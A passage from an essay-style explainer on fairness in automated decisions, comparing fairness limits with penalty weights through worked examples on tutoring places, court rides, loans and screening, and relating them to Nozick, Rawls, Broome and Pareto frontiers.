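A limit of 20 places rules out the first two rows, and the best remaining split is 60/40, with 79.0 graduates. A penalty of 0.05 gives the same split, because 78.0 is the highest figure in its column. A penalty of 0.1 and a limit of zero both give 50/50, with 77.5 graduates.

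The λ that reproduces a limit equals the benefit lost by tightening that limit by one unit, which economists call its shadow price. This is why λ = 0.05 matches a limit of 20. Moving one place from A to B narrows the difference by two places, so each move reduces the penalty by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 graduates. At 60/40, the last place adds 0.7 graduates in A and 0.6 in B, so another move would lose 0.1 graduates and cancel that reduction. If a city with a limit of 20 tightened it to 19, the best attainable total would fall by about 0.05 graduates, the same value as λ.

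The number of graduates lost for each one-place cut in the difference rises as the limit gets tighter. Cutting the difference from 40 places to 39 loses about a thousandth of a graduate, while cutting it from 1 to 0 loses about a tenth. Once the difference is zero, a larger λ changes nothing, so a city that announced λ = 100 would divide the places exactly as a city with λ = 0.1 does.

### When no penalty gives the right answer

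A rule that is best under a penalty is always best under some limit. If another rule had more benefit and no more unfairness, it would score higher after the penalty, so the first rule could not have been the best.

The reverse does not always hold. Suppose the city has to buy tutoring in one of three packages, 70/30, 60/40 or 50/50, and poor organisation means that 60/40 adds only 78 graduates instead of 79. With a limit of 20 places, the city would still choose 60/40, since 50/50 adds 77.5. But no value of λ makes the city choose it, because λ would have to be above 0.075 for 60/40 to beat 70/30 and below 0.025 for it to beat 50/50. As λ rises, the city's choice changes directly from 70/30 to 50/50.

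The limit and the penalty are equivalent when each step towards fairness reduces total benefit by at least as much as the one before, as in the original example. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove the general version for convex problems, which have this property. They add that modern neural networks rarely have it, and give a small example where every penalty leads to a result that either breaks the limit or is stricter than the limit requires. They argue that engineers should use limits whenever a requirement is not negotiable.

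Part of their case is practical, because a suitable penalty weight can be hard to find. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that brought the average closer to 70%, but each attempt means training the model again.

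Their alternative adjusts λ during training, raising it when the model exceeds the limit and lowering it when the model is below the limit. The city could do this by hand. Starting from λ = 0, it finds a difference of 40 places, which is 20 over the limit. If it raises λ by 0.001 for each excess place, λ becomes 0.02 and the difference falls to 32. The next two steps reduce the difference to 27.2 and then 24.3, and it eventually settles at 20, with λ = 0.05. The city therefore chooses the limit and calculates λ from it. In the classifier experiment, this method met the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes tried and reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target.

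Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a limit makes decision makers more accountable. Outsiders can check whether a model meets a stated limit, and raising the limit is a visible change of policy. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. This seems right, though a limit can mislead too, because a model that meets it on the training data may exceed it on new cases. They concede this, and also that a penalty is the better description when the decision maker's preference has no natural cut-off.

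### Why λ means nothing without its units

The city's λ of 0.05 is in graduates per place of difference. If the city measured the difference as a share of all places, 20 places would become 0.2, and λ would have to be 5 to give the same penalty. The policy would be the same, even though λ would be a hundred times larger. If the city measured unfairness by the gap in graduates added rather than in places, it would need a λ of about 0.077 to reach 60/40.

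Even when its units are stated, the same λ can give fairness a different weight in different cities. In a second city with twice as many pupils and places but otherwise the same, a penalty of 0.05 per place leads to the same proportions as in the first, 120 places to 80. A penalty of 5 on the share leads instead to 130 places to 70. The benefits have doubled while the share has stayed the same, so the penalty counts half as much relative to the benefits.

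A limit of "at most 20 places in 100" is easier to grasp because it is in the same units as the thing it limits. But a reader who knows only the limit cannot tell whether the city gave up half a graduate or ten to meet it. They would also need the marginal loss in graduates or, better, the total number of graduates with and without the limit.

### Rides to court

*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller model. It studies how a public defender's office might pay for clients' rides to court. In the United States, people who miss a court date can be arrested and jailed for weeks, and some miss it because they have no way to get there. The office, in Santa Clara County, California, represents tens of thousands of people who cannot afford a lawyer.

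The obvious rule ranks clients by how much a ride would raise their chance of attending court, divided by what the ride costs, and funds rides down the list until the money runs out. This favours people who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheap. The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further away than its white residents. The researchers applied the rule to the office's records, assuming that a ride costs $5 a mile and that everyone who gets one attends. With a budget of about $80,000, the rule would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

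Nobody designed the rule to treat the groups differently, and a policymaker might well accept fewer court appearances for more equal spending. To express this, the researchers first give each client a reward:

reward = (a + c₁·y) × (1 + c₂·f).

Here *a* is 1 if the client gets a ride, *y* is 1 if the client attends, and *f* is 1 if the client often encounters the police, which makes an outstanding warrant more dangerous. The policymaker chooses c₁ and c₂. With the invented values c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 0.5, a client who gets a ride and attends counts as 5, or as 7.5 if they often encounter the police. A client who attends without a ride counts for less, 4 or 6, because the formula treats the ride as a benefit in itself.

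The full objective is the average reward minus a penalty for each group:

average reward − sum over groups of λ × |average spending on the group − average spending on everyone|.

The vertical bars turn a shortfall into a positive number, so spending too little on a group and spending too much both count against the policy. Finally, average spending per client may not exceed a budget. The model therefore uses a welfare weight for people at greater risk of arrest, a penalty for unequal spending and a limit on total spending. The budget is a limit rather than a penalty because the office cannot spend money it does not have, however many extra court appearances the spending would produce.

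A computer can find the best policy by linear programming, a standard method for problems in which every quantity is a sum of unknowns multiplied by known numbers. The unknowns are the probabilities that each type of client gets each kind of help. The reward and the budget already have the right form, but the absolute value does not. The researchers therefore add one extra unknown per group, a "slack variable" *w*, and replace the absolute value with

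−w ≤ spending gap ≤ w,

while subtracting λ·w from the objective. If spending on a group is $2 below the average, *w* has to be at least 2. Any larger *w* would only lower the objective, so the best solution has *w* equal to exactly 2, the size of the gap. With 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five kinds of help, the calculation takes a second or two. To turn the penalty into a limit, the office would only have to replace *w* with a fixed ε and drop the λ term.

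The researchers also simulated a programme that learns who benefits as it goes along, with a budget of $5 per client, a reward for attendance alone and λ = 0.004. This weight is larger than it looks because it applies to averages. Among 1,000 clients, it treats each dollar of a group's spending gap as equivalent to four missed appearances. With one learning method, spending on Vietnamese clients was $2.21 below the average, compared with $3.36 below it when λ was zero. Two other methods also narrowed the gap by about a dollar. If the researchers had measured spending in cents, the same policy would have had a λ of 0.00004. Readers could hardly guess from either value of λ that a gap of more than a dollar would remain, which supports publishing results along with weights. Neither would show whether people want such a compromise at all, although most respondents in the researchers' own small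 poll did.

### Data, training and thresholds

Engineers can build fairness into a system at three points. They can change the data before training, for example by giving some records more weight. They can add the limit or penalty during training. Or they can change the decision thresholds after training, without changing the model.

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, add a fairness penalty to training. The penalty concerns individuals rather than groups, and compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people. Training minimises prediction error plus λ times the average squared difference. This λ would be very hard to explain to the public because it trades a technical measure of error against a squared difference between predictions, and neither is in units of anything that happens to a person.

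*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) uses limits instead. It trains reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers while it learns from human preferences, and sets a tolerance for how far the model's behaviour may differ between demographic groups. As in the method of Ramirez and colleagues, λ adjusts automatically during training. In a test on American employment data, the average gap on the paper's demographic parity measure fell from 0.037 to 0.007, with no loss of accuracy. Changing the thresholds of an ordinary model reduced the gap only to 0.026. The limit is least dependable for small minorities, who may need it most, because the method's mathematical guarantee allows the model to exceed the tolerance by an amount that depends partly on the size of the smallest group.

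Choi and colleagues argue that fair data does not guarantee a fair model, and that new thresholds cannot correct poor probability estimates. Both points are sound, but when the estimates are good, thresholds make decisions easier to explain. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues prove that when the only options in the rides model are ride or no ride, at least one optimal policy uses a single threshold for each group. The office gives a ride to everyone whose gain per dollar exceeds their group's threshold, so the distance between the thresholds shows the effect of λ.

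Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, derive thresholds without using groups. They give profit a weight of 1 − α and the decision subjects' welfare a weight of α, and approve everyone for whom the weighted sum is not negative. (This α is unrelated to the α of the welfare functions.) The loan applicant with a 0.75 chance of repaying costs the bank $25 on average and gains the equivalent of $50, so the rule approves this loan once α reaches one third. The applicant with a 0.70 chance costs the bank $50 and gains $20, so α has to reach about 0.71. Rolf and colleagues also show that their weighted rules are equivalent to a broad class of rules that maximise profit under a fairness constraint. A bank that adopts a constraint can therefore be acting as if it had chosen a weight for welfare.

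### When the facts change

When circumstances change, the choice between limit and penalty is more than a matter of convenience, even if the problem is well behaved. Suppose the city learns that tutoring helps pupils in B less than it thought, so the *b*-th place adds 0.6 − 0.005*b* graduates instead of 0.8 − 0.005*b*. The greatest total is now 75.5 graduates, at 90/10.

With its limit of 20 places on the gap, the city stays at 60/40 but now gives up 4.5 graduates instead of half a graduate. Tightening the limit by one place would lose about 0.15 more graduates, three times as many as before. With its penalty of 0.05, the city moves to 80/20 and still gives up only half a graduate. The penalty fixes how many graduates the city will give up to narrow the gap by one more place, so the split changes, whereas under the limit the split stays the same and that number rises.

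Pupils in B who believe they are entitled to a nearly equal share will see the move to 80/20 as a betrayal, because the city has responded to their bad luck by taking away half their places. People who see equal shares as one good among several will ask why four and a half young people should go without a diploma to preserve a ratio. The city cannot settle this disagreement with mathematics, but to use the mathematics it must state which view it agrees with.

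### Fairness as a right

The philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known statement of the idea that rights limit the pursuit of good results. Nozick called such rights side constraints. Course notes from Pomona College illustrate the idea with a sheriff who can prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people, but only by executing one innocent person. If the right to life were a goal, the sheriff should do whatever leads to the fewest innocent deaths. On Nozick's view, the sheriff may not execute an innocent person, even to save the ten. In the notation above, the right is a limit with ε = 0, and it applies to the sheriff's own acts rather than to the total number of violations in the world.

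People who treat group fairness as a side constraint use the structure of Nozick's theory without its content, and the structure fits badly. It is hard to think of a right that permits a difference of 20 places but forbids 21. Nozick's rights also belong to individuals, and no individual pupil in B has a right to a place under a 60/40 split. More basically, Nozick would also have objected to having a public tutoring scheme at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he thought a state legitimate only if it confines itself to protecting life, liberty, property and contract.

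The structure is better suited to rules about how to treat each person, such as a rule that a system may never use a person's race. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) examines the effects of this rule on screening for diabetes, where patients typically benefit from a test if their risk is above 1.5%. A model that ignored race underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. About 14% of Asian patients would have missed a test worth having, and about 9% of white patients would have had a test that wasn't. The researchers accept that a person could still defend the rule, for instance because using race in medicine might encourage false beliefs about inherent differences, and ask only that its defenders acknowledge the harm it does.

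They also worked out the effect of equal screening rates. At the 1.5% threshold, doctors would test 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To test 85% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to about 2.5% for Asian patients and lower it to about 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a useful test, and some white patients would have a test that did them more harm than good. Screening is not scarce, so testing fewer Asian patients would not free up tests for anyone else. It is strange to treat equal rates as a right when enforcing them harms members of every group they are meant to protect, and this seems to me the best evidence against treating them as a limit everywhere.

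Even the rights in Nozick's theory may not be absolute, since *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* leaves open whether a person may violate one to avert a moral catastrophe. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that the book's argument moves from "to some extent" to "entirely". A right that gives way when respecting it would do enough harm lies between a limit and a penalty. It works like a limit in ordinary conditions and like a penalty with a very large λ in extreme ones.

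Rawls ranked principles instead of weighing them. Basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, and only then the rule that inequalities must benefit the worst-off. A society may not trade away a basic liberty for higher incomes, however large the gain. A city that put equal numbers of places first in this way would choose 50/50 and consider total benefit only when deciding which pupils in each group get the places. A λ of 0.1 has the same effect on the original figures, but on the revised figures it leads to 70/30, and the city would need a λ of 0.2 to stay at 50/50. Unlike a ranking, a weight may need to be adjusted when the figures change to keep the same split. However, Rawls applied the priority of liberty only to societies in reasonably favourable conditions, so his ranking has an exception too.

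Philosophical labels are not much help in sorting these positions. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) places Rawlsian justice under deontological ethics, the ethics of duties and rules, but notes that it also has a max-min form. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues regard parity as deontological if a designer imposes it for its own sake. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) calls research on parity consequentialist, because it compares results across groups, and reserves "deontological" for rules about how a model may respond to its inputs, such as a rule that a better exam result must never lower an applicant's score. The disagreement is understandable, since equal approval rates are an outcome that some people also treat as a rule.

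### Fairness as something owed, but not the only thing

The philosopher John Broome takes a middle position. He holds that some people have claims to a good, meaning that someone owes it to them, and that fairness requires satisfying these claims in proportion to their strength. Fairness in this sense is purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his remark that if all the candidates get the same amount, fairness is perfectly achieved, even if that amount is nothing.

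A city that closed its tutoring scheme would therefore be perfectly fair to pupils with equal claims. Broome can accept this because other considerations can outweigh fairness. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome, 1994) applies the idea to the rationing of medical care, where fairness and doing the most good sometimes conflict. The account thus supports something like the penalty form, in which fairness is a distinct consideration with a weight. *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* recounts how later philosophers have wanted fairness to depend also on how fully people's claims are met. On that view, closing the scheme would be unfair as well as wasteful.

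Broome's theory has an awkward consequence for the city, because claims belong to pupils, not groups. Sharadin (2016) explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* that when a good cannot be divided, as a tutoring place cannot, Broome recommends a lottery in which stronger claims get better chances. Suppose two pupils compete for one place, which would add 0.7 to the first pupil's chance of graduating and 0.6 to the second's, and suppose that the strength of a claim is proportional to the gain. The first pupil should then have a 54% chance of the place and the second a 46% chance, regardless of whether they belong to group A or B. A city that maximises total benefit would give the place to the first pupil. The lottery produces about 0.05 fewer graduates on average, but it gives the second pupil a chance of the place.

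Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths*, object that the weights for such a lottery are almost impossible to calculate. Gain is only one possible basis for the strength of a claim; need, past disadvantage and effort are others, and they have no common scale. The same difficulty affects λ, so it is not a reason to prefer the penalty form to Broome's lottery.

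### The argument for adding

If fairness is one good among several, the decision maker still needs to know how to combine it with the others. A decision maker who subtracts λ·U assumes that the goods should be added. Kinney (2025) defends this assumption in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, using Harsanyi's 1955 theorem.

Kinney replaces Harsanyi's individuals with imaginary agents, each of whom cares about a single measure, such as accuracy or equal opportunity. Each agent has a curve showing how good each level of its measure is. The crucial premise, taken from Harsanyi, is that the overall evaluation must rank two gambles equally whenever every agent is indifferent between them. The overall value is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the agents' values. The theorem does not determine the weights, which Kinney thinks people should settle by deliberation.

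The premise is stronger than it looks. Suppose the city must choose between two untested systems. The first has an even chance of adding 80 graduates with equal places, and otherwise adds 60 with a difference of 40 places. The second has an even chance of adding 80 graduates with a difference of 40 places, and otherwise adds 60 with equal places. The agent who cares only about graduates and the agent who cares only about the difference each see the same odds in both systems, so the premise requires the city to be indifferent between them. But a difference of 40 places is arguably worse when the total benefit is small, because the group with fewer places may then end up with almost nothing. Someone who thinks so will prefer the second system, and I do not think that is a mistake.

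Kinney acknowledges that the basic version of the argument assumes people do not care about interactions between measures, but replies that this assumption is only for ease of exposition. The theorem still holds if the list of values includes some that depend on several measures at once. This is correct, but if the list may include any function of accuracy and fairness together, then any way of combining them counts as a weighted sum, and the conclusion has very little content. Even the Nash product counts, as a sum with one term. The argument supports adding separate scores for accuracy and fairness only for people who already believe that the importance of one does not depend on the level of the other.

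Adding is also compatible with limits. An agent's curve can be flat up to a difference of 20 places and then drop by the equivalent of 1,000 graduates. A city that added up such values would act as if it had a limit, as long as it knew what each split would be. It would still accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of exceeding the limit in return for slightly more than one extra graduate, and someone who believes in side constraints might refuse that trade.

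Kinney mentions a further objection from the philosophers Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. They hold that what matters is how people fare once the uncertainty is over, so two gambles that look equally good to everyone beforehand can still differ morally if only one of them might leave somebody very badly off. Kinney answers that the agents in this argument are imaginary, so letting one of them do badly does not wrong them. This answer is only partly convincing, because a fairness measure summarises what happens to real people, and a very bad value usually means that some of them fared very badly.

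Kinney tests the method on the COMPAS records of 7,212 defendants, using two measures of accuracy and one of equal opportunity. The equal opportunity gap between Black and other defendants is 0.145. Kinney first values each measure at one divided by its distance from perfection, which gives 6.90 for equal opportunity and 2.18 and 1.35 for the two kinds of accuracy. COMPAS therefore gets its best overall rating from someone who cares only about equal opportunity, which is odd for a system notorious for racial unfairness. Kinney suggests either accepting that COMPAS is even more inaccurate than it is unfair, or using a logarithmic curve for fairness, which lowers 6.90 to 1.93 and gives one of the accuracy measures the highest value. A simpler explanation is that the result depends on the unit used for the gap. If the gap is written as 14.5 percentage points instead of 0.145, its value under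 the first method drops from 6.90 to 0.07, and the person who cares only about equal opportunity gives COMPAS its lowest rating.

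## The best available compromises between fairness and benefit

Some decision rules are poor choices whatever weight a decision maker gives to fairness. If the city gave 80 tutoring places to group A and 20 to group B, it would add 79 graduates, the same as with a 60/40 split, but the difference in places would be 60 instead of 20. Nobody who wants more graduates, more equal places or a mixture of the two has a reason to prefer 80/20. One rule dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The rules that no other rule dominates form the Pareto frontier.

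### The frontier for the tutoring places

If group A gets *g* more places than group B, the number of graduates falls short of the greatest possible total, 79.5, by

loss = 0.00125 × (40 − *g*)².

On a graph of the number of graduates against the difference in places, the frontier starts at 77.5 graduates with equal places. It rises steeply, then flattens, and ends at 79.5 graduates with a difference of 40. Differences above 40 produce fewer graduates, so those splits are off the frontier.

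A city that starts at 70/30 and moves towards parity follows this curve from right to left. Reducing the difference by the first ten places means about 0.13 fewer graduates, and reducing it by the last ten means about 0.88 fewer. Halving the difference loses a quarter as many graduates as closing it. The first steps lose few graduates because the places they move are almost equally likely to produce a graduate in either group.

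A city can also be below the curve. Suppose each group has exactly 100 pupils and the city divides the places 60/40, but draws lots within each group instead of choosing the pupils who would gain most. It would add 67 graduates instead of 79. Because this shortfall of 12 comes from the lottery, the city would be wrong to attribute it to fairness. With a better method of selection, it could have more graduates and more equal places at the same time.

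The frontier also depends on how the city measures fairness. A 45/55 split is not on the frontier above, because 55/45 has the same difference in places and adds two more graduates. If the city instead measures fairness by the difference in graduates added, the frontier runs from 70/30 to about 42/58 and includes 45/55.

### A separate threshold for each group

For yes-or-no decisions such as loans, the rules on the frontier have a simple form. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, describe each decision with two utility matrices, one for the decision maker and one for the decision subject. Each matrix has four entries, because there are two possible decisions and two possible outcomes. With the invented amounts from the loan example, they are:

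| Decision and outcome | Bank's utility | Borrower's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, and the borrower repays | +$100 | +$200 |
| Approve, and the borrower defaults | −$400 | −$400 |
| Refuse someone who would have repaid | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse someone who would have defaulted | 0 | 0 |

The decision maker must prefer a correct decision to a mistaken one, but the subjects' utility matrix can contain any numbers and can differ between groups. The fairness score can be the difference between the groups' average utilities or, for a max-min standard, the lower of the two averages. The familiar fairness measures are special cases. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, a group's average utility is its approval rate, and the score measures demographic parity. Averaging the same values only over people who would repay gives equal opportunity.

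Wilms and Heitz prove that every rule on the frontier between the decision maker's utility and such a score applies one threshold per group to the predicted probability of success, without randomization. Hardt and colleagues and Corbett-Davies and colleagues had proved similar results for exact parity on particular measures. The new theorem also covers partial fairness and standards other than equality. The tutoring splits also have one threshold per group.

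The proof works by exchange. Suppose the bank approves some urban applicants with a 0.75 chance of repaying while refusing others with a 0.85 chance. It could withdraw 11 of the loans at 0.75 and make 5 new ones at 0.85. Each withdrawn loan was worth $50 to the borrower on average, and each new one is worth $110, so urban applicants lose $550 and gain $550. Their average benefit and the fairness score stay the same. But the bank avoids an expected loss of $25 on each of the 11 loans and expects to earn $25 on each of the 5, so its expected profit rises by $400. The original rule was therefore not on the frontier. As long as loans benefit borrowers on average, the bank can keep making such exchanges until it approves everyone above some cut-off and nobody below it.

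Only some pairs of cut-offs are on the frontier, so the decision maker has to search for them. Wilms and Heitz try a grid of cut-offs for each group, calculate the utility and fairness score of every combination, and discard the dominated ones. In their invented example they used 1,000 cut-offs per group. Each cut-off can select either the people above it or the people below it, which makes four million combinations. The calculation needs only the distribution of predicted probabilities within each group. No system using the same information can do better than the resulting frontier, but better information about applicants could move it.

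A method can in effect apply separate cut-offs to different groups even when group membership is left out of its data. Wilms and Heitz used census records to examine an existing method that searches for compromises between accuracy and equal approval rates. The method had no access to the protected characteristic. When it had to keep approval rates within five percentage points of each other, it in effect lowered the cut-off for one group and raised it for the other, though the cut-offs were not sharp. It could do this because other details in the records reveal group membership fairly well. This is a single case, but it raises a difficulty for any law that forbids explicit group cut-offs while permitting methods that imitate them.

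The theorem handles only one fairness score at a time, so it does not cover equalised odds, which requires equality on two. It also assumes that everyone in a group has the same utility matrix, so a default counts the same for a borrower it ruins as for one it only inconveniences.

### When the rule refuses the people most likely to succeed

Some of the cut-offs on the frontier run the wrong way. In one example that Wilms and Heitz calculate, the decision could be whether to give a treatment that saves sick patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones. A patient gains 1 unit from the treatment if ill and loses 1 if not, so treatment is worthwhile for the patient if the chance of illness is above one half. The decision maker gains 1 from treating an ill patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so it wants to treat everyone whose chance of illness is above one third. The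 average chance of illness is 45% in group 0 and 62.5% in group 1.

The best possible rule for group 0 gives its members an average benefit of only about 0.08, while treating everyone in group 1 gives an average of 0.25. The two averages can therefore be equal only if group 1 does worse, and the decision maker will look for the way to do this with the smallest loss. The decision maker loses less by refusing the patients who need the treatment most. Refusing one patient with a 90% chance of illness removes 0.8 units of expected benefit from the group, and the decision maker loses 0.85. Removing the same benefit by refusing patients with a 60% chance takes four refusals, and the decision maker loses 1.6.

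On the paper's distributions, the exact-equality policy treats patients in group 0 whose chance of illness is above about 0.44 and patients in group 1 whose chance is *below* about 0.73. This leaves more than a quarter of group 1 untreated, and they are the patients most likely to be ill. An ordinary threshold could also reach equality, but only by refusing treatment to about nine in ten members of group 1.

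This is levelling down, since the treatment is not scarce and denying it to group 1 does not help group 0. The problem is the fairness score, not the search for the best compromise. If the score were the average benefit of the worse-off group, as in the max-min standard, the decision maker would have no reason to harm group 1. Wilms and Heitz show that reversed cut-offs cannot arise when the score compares approval rates. They can arise when a favourable decision helps some people and harms others on average, or when the score compares predictive value. Such a reversal might go unnoticed in a complicated model.

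### Whose utility is on the frontier

Wilms and Heitz, like Gupta and colleagues, trade fairness against the decision maker's utility, which need not be total benefit. Suppose the urban and rural applicants had identical chances of repaying. Approving everyone above 0.8 would maximize the bank's profit and treat the groups equally, so the frontier would consist of that one rule. The threshold that maximizes total benefit, 0.73, would look like a mistake on this graph because it would bring less profit and no more equality.

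This choice is not mathematically necessary, because the theorem also holds if the bank's gains and losses are replaced by the combined gains and losses of bank and borrower. The published frontiers show how much the organisation loses by being fairer, so a different graph is needed to show how much everyone loses in total.

Accuracy is further than utility from what matters to people, as the German lending data showed. When Gupta and colleagues measured the compromises directly in profit and borrowers' welfare, how much utility the bank lost to fairness depended heavily on the fairness standard. With separate rules for men and women, the bank could keep about 98% of its greatest possible utility under a Rawlsian (max-min) standard, but less than 75% when the difference between the groups' averages was reduced to zero.

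A likely reason is that a repaid loan benefits both the borrower and the bank, so a bank that wants profit and a planner who wants to help the worse-off group often agree, while closing a gap can mean lending less to the better-off group. However, the percentages depend on assumptions. Gupta and colleagues gave borrowers 10 units for a loan they repaid, −5 for a default and −1 for being refused a loan they would have repaid, and assumed that a default costs the bank only 1% of the loan. The figures are therefore better evidence that the choice of standard matters than of how much either standard would cost a real bank.

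### When drawing lots does better

A decision maker can also leave some decisions to chance. Gupta and colleagues study rules under which the chance of approval rises smoothly with the predicted probability of repayment, instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Under one such rule, an applicant with a predicted probability of 0.6 has a 73% chance of getting the loan, and an applicant at 0.4 has a 27% chance.

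Choosing at random between two options can help where the frontier dips inward. The city's three tutoring packages had such a dip at 60/40, where poor organisation cut the number of added graduates to 78. If the city tossed a coin between 70/30 and 50/50, it would expect to add 78.5 graduates with an average difference of 20 places. That beats the 60/40 package on graduates and equals it on fairness, if fairness is judged by the average difference. After the toss, though, the difference is either 40 places or none. If it is 40, Group B could reasonably object that the division is unfair even though a fair coin chose it.

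Separate draws for each applicant avoid part of this problem. If a bank makes thousands of draws, approval rates will be close to their expected values, and the groups will fare roughly as planned. Applicants with identical records still get different answers. Broome would object to this less than most people might, since he recommends lotteries for goods that cannot be divided. But under one rule that Gupta and colleagues found for the German data, the bank decided almost without chance in one group and drew lots over a wide range in the other. Applicants in the second group might well ask why chance played a larger part in their decisions.

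Whether drawing lots improves the compromise depends on the stakes. Gupta and colleagues conclude that lots help when the decision maker gains much more from a success than it loses from a failure, if fairness means a small difference between groups. Under the Rawlsian standard, the decision maker's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group. Their tests on five datasets are broadly consistent with this. On nearly 99,000 applications to the lender Home Credit, they measured how much of the area between the worst and best conceivable outcomes a set of rules covered. With one rule for both groups, lots raised the figure from 1% to 30% when fairness meant a small difference between groups, and left it at 85% under the Rawlsian standard. In simulated lending, lots brought no improvement when a failure cost at least as much as a success earned. This condition would apply to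 the bank in the table above, which loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

These results differ from the theorem that the best rules involve no chance because the two consider different kinds of rules without lots. Gupta and colleagues compare lots only with ordinary thresholds, which approve the people above them, while Wilms and Heitz also allow thresholds that approve the people below. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that even rules barred from using group membership do not need lots if they can use all the other recorded details freely and few people are exactly on the borderline. Lots therefore make up for restrictions on the rule. These restrictions may be worth keeping, since a bank might sensibly prefer a lottery near the threshold to a rule that turns away its best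 applicants.

When there are more than two possible decisions, a classifier that decides without drawing lots may be less accurate or slightly exceed the fairness limit, according to *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026).

### Estimating the frontier from records

All this assumes that the decision maker knows everyone's true probability of success. In practice it has estimates from a limited number of records. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the frontier between accuracy and fairness from two facts about each person, their predicted probability and their group. If fairness means equal approval rates and λ is the penalty weight on the difference, the best cut-offs are

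threshold = 0.5 ± λ ÷ (2 × the group's share of the population),

with a minus sign for the group that has the lower approval rate.

In the formula, each group's threshold depends on the group's size as well as on λ. Suppose λ is 0.05, so that one percentage point of difference in approval rates counts as much as a twentieth of a point of accuracy. If the group with the lower approval rate is a tenth of the population, its threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the majority's rises only to about 0.53. One more approval changes a small group's rate much more than a large group's, so making most of the adjustment in the small group narrows the difference with the least loss of accuracy.

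The estimates are also weakest for small groups. Sharma and colleagues calculate how many records are enough to guarantee a given precision. With λ at 0.05, about 900 records are enough to put a threshold within 0.01 of its correct value, with 95% confidence, for a group that makes up half the population. For a group that makes up a tenth, about 550,000 are needed for the same guarantee. These figures are cautious, and far fewer records would usually be enough, but smaller groups do need more. The number needed also grows with the square of λ, so a stronger correction needs more data. Neither figure accounts for errors in the predicted probabilities.

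Sharma and colleagues compared the estimated frontier with existing methods on simulated data, images and census records. At each level of fairness, the frontier had a lower error rate than every existing method except one, which calculates a different kind of bound. Many systems in use may therefore be able to become both fairer and more accurate. A company that reports that a fairness requirement reduced accuracy should say whether it has compared its system with an estimate of the frontier, because the loss may come from its training method.

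### Applicants whose outcomes nobody saw

A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. Similarly, a court cannot learn whether a defendant it detains would have missed a hearing. If refused applicants differ from approved ones in ways the records do not show, an estimated frontier between fairness and benefit may be inaccurate.

Liu and colleagues wrote their paper on frontiers to address this problem. One solution is to assume that, among people with the same recorded details, those approved and those refused are equally likely to repay. The full frontier can then be estimated. But the assumption fails when a loan officer or judge knows something that is not in the file, which is often the case.

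Their other solution makes no assumption about the missing outcomes. It considers the case most favorable to the existing rule, in which every missing outcome would have matched the rule's prediction. If another rule is still more accurate for both groups in that case, with approval rates no further apart, the existing rule cannot be on the frontier.

Suppose a bank's new model would refuse all 100 past applicants of a certain type. Loan officers approved 80 of them, of whom 60 repaid and 20 defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 20 would have repaid. Even if all 20 would have defaulted, approval would be correct for 60 of the 100 and refusal for only 40, so approving this type of applicant is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes. If the officers had approved only 40 people and 30 had repaid, refusal could be correct for as many as 70, and the records would not show which decision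 is more accurate.

Liu and colleagues prove the stronger result that, when the existing rule fails the test, a single alternative is more accurate for both groups under every possible set of missing outcomes, without widening the gap between their approval rates. This could be useful to a regulator, who would not have to guess what the refused applicants would have done. However, the method requires that past decision makers approved some people of every recorded type and saw both successes and failures among them, which rules out a bank that has always refused everyone below a strict threshold. The result also applies only when the two objectives are accuracy and equal approval rates, so it does not show whether the alternative would increase total benefit.

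### Changing the compromise after training

A decision maker may need to move along the frontier after a system is in use, for instance because a regulator tightens a limit or the public objects to the chosen weight. Engineers must retrain the model if they built the weight into training, but they can change the weight in moments if it affects only the thresholds.

Moving the thresholds is enough in theory, because the frontier consists of threshold rules, but the results are only as good as the model's probability estimates. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) report in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* that moving thresholds often loses more accuracy than training for fairness does. They therefore train the model so that the trade-off can be adjusted afterward.

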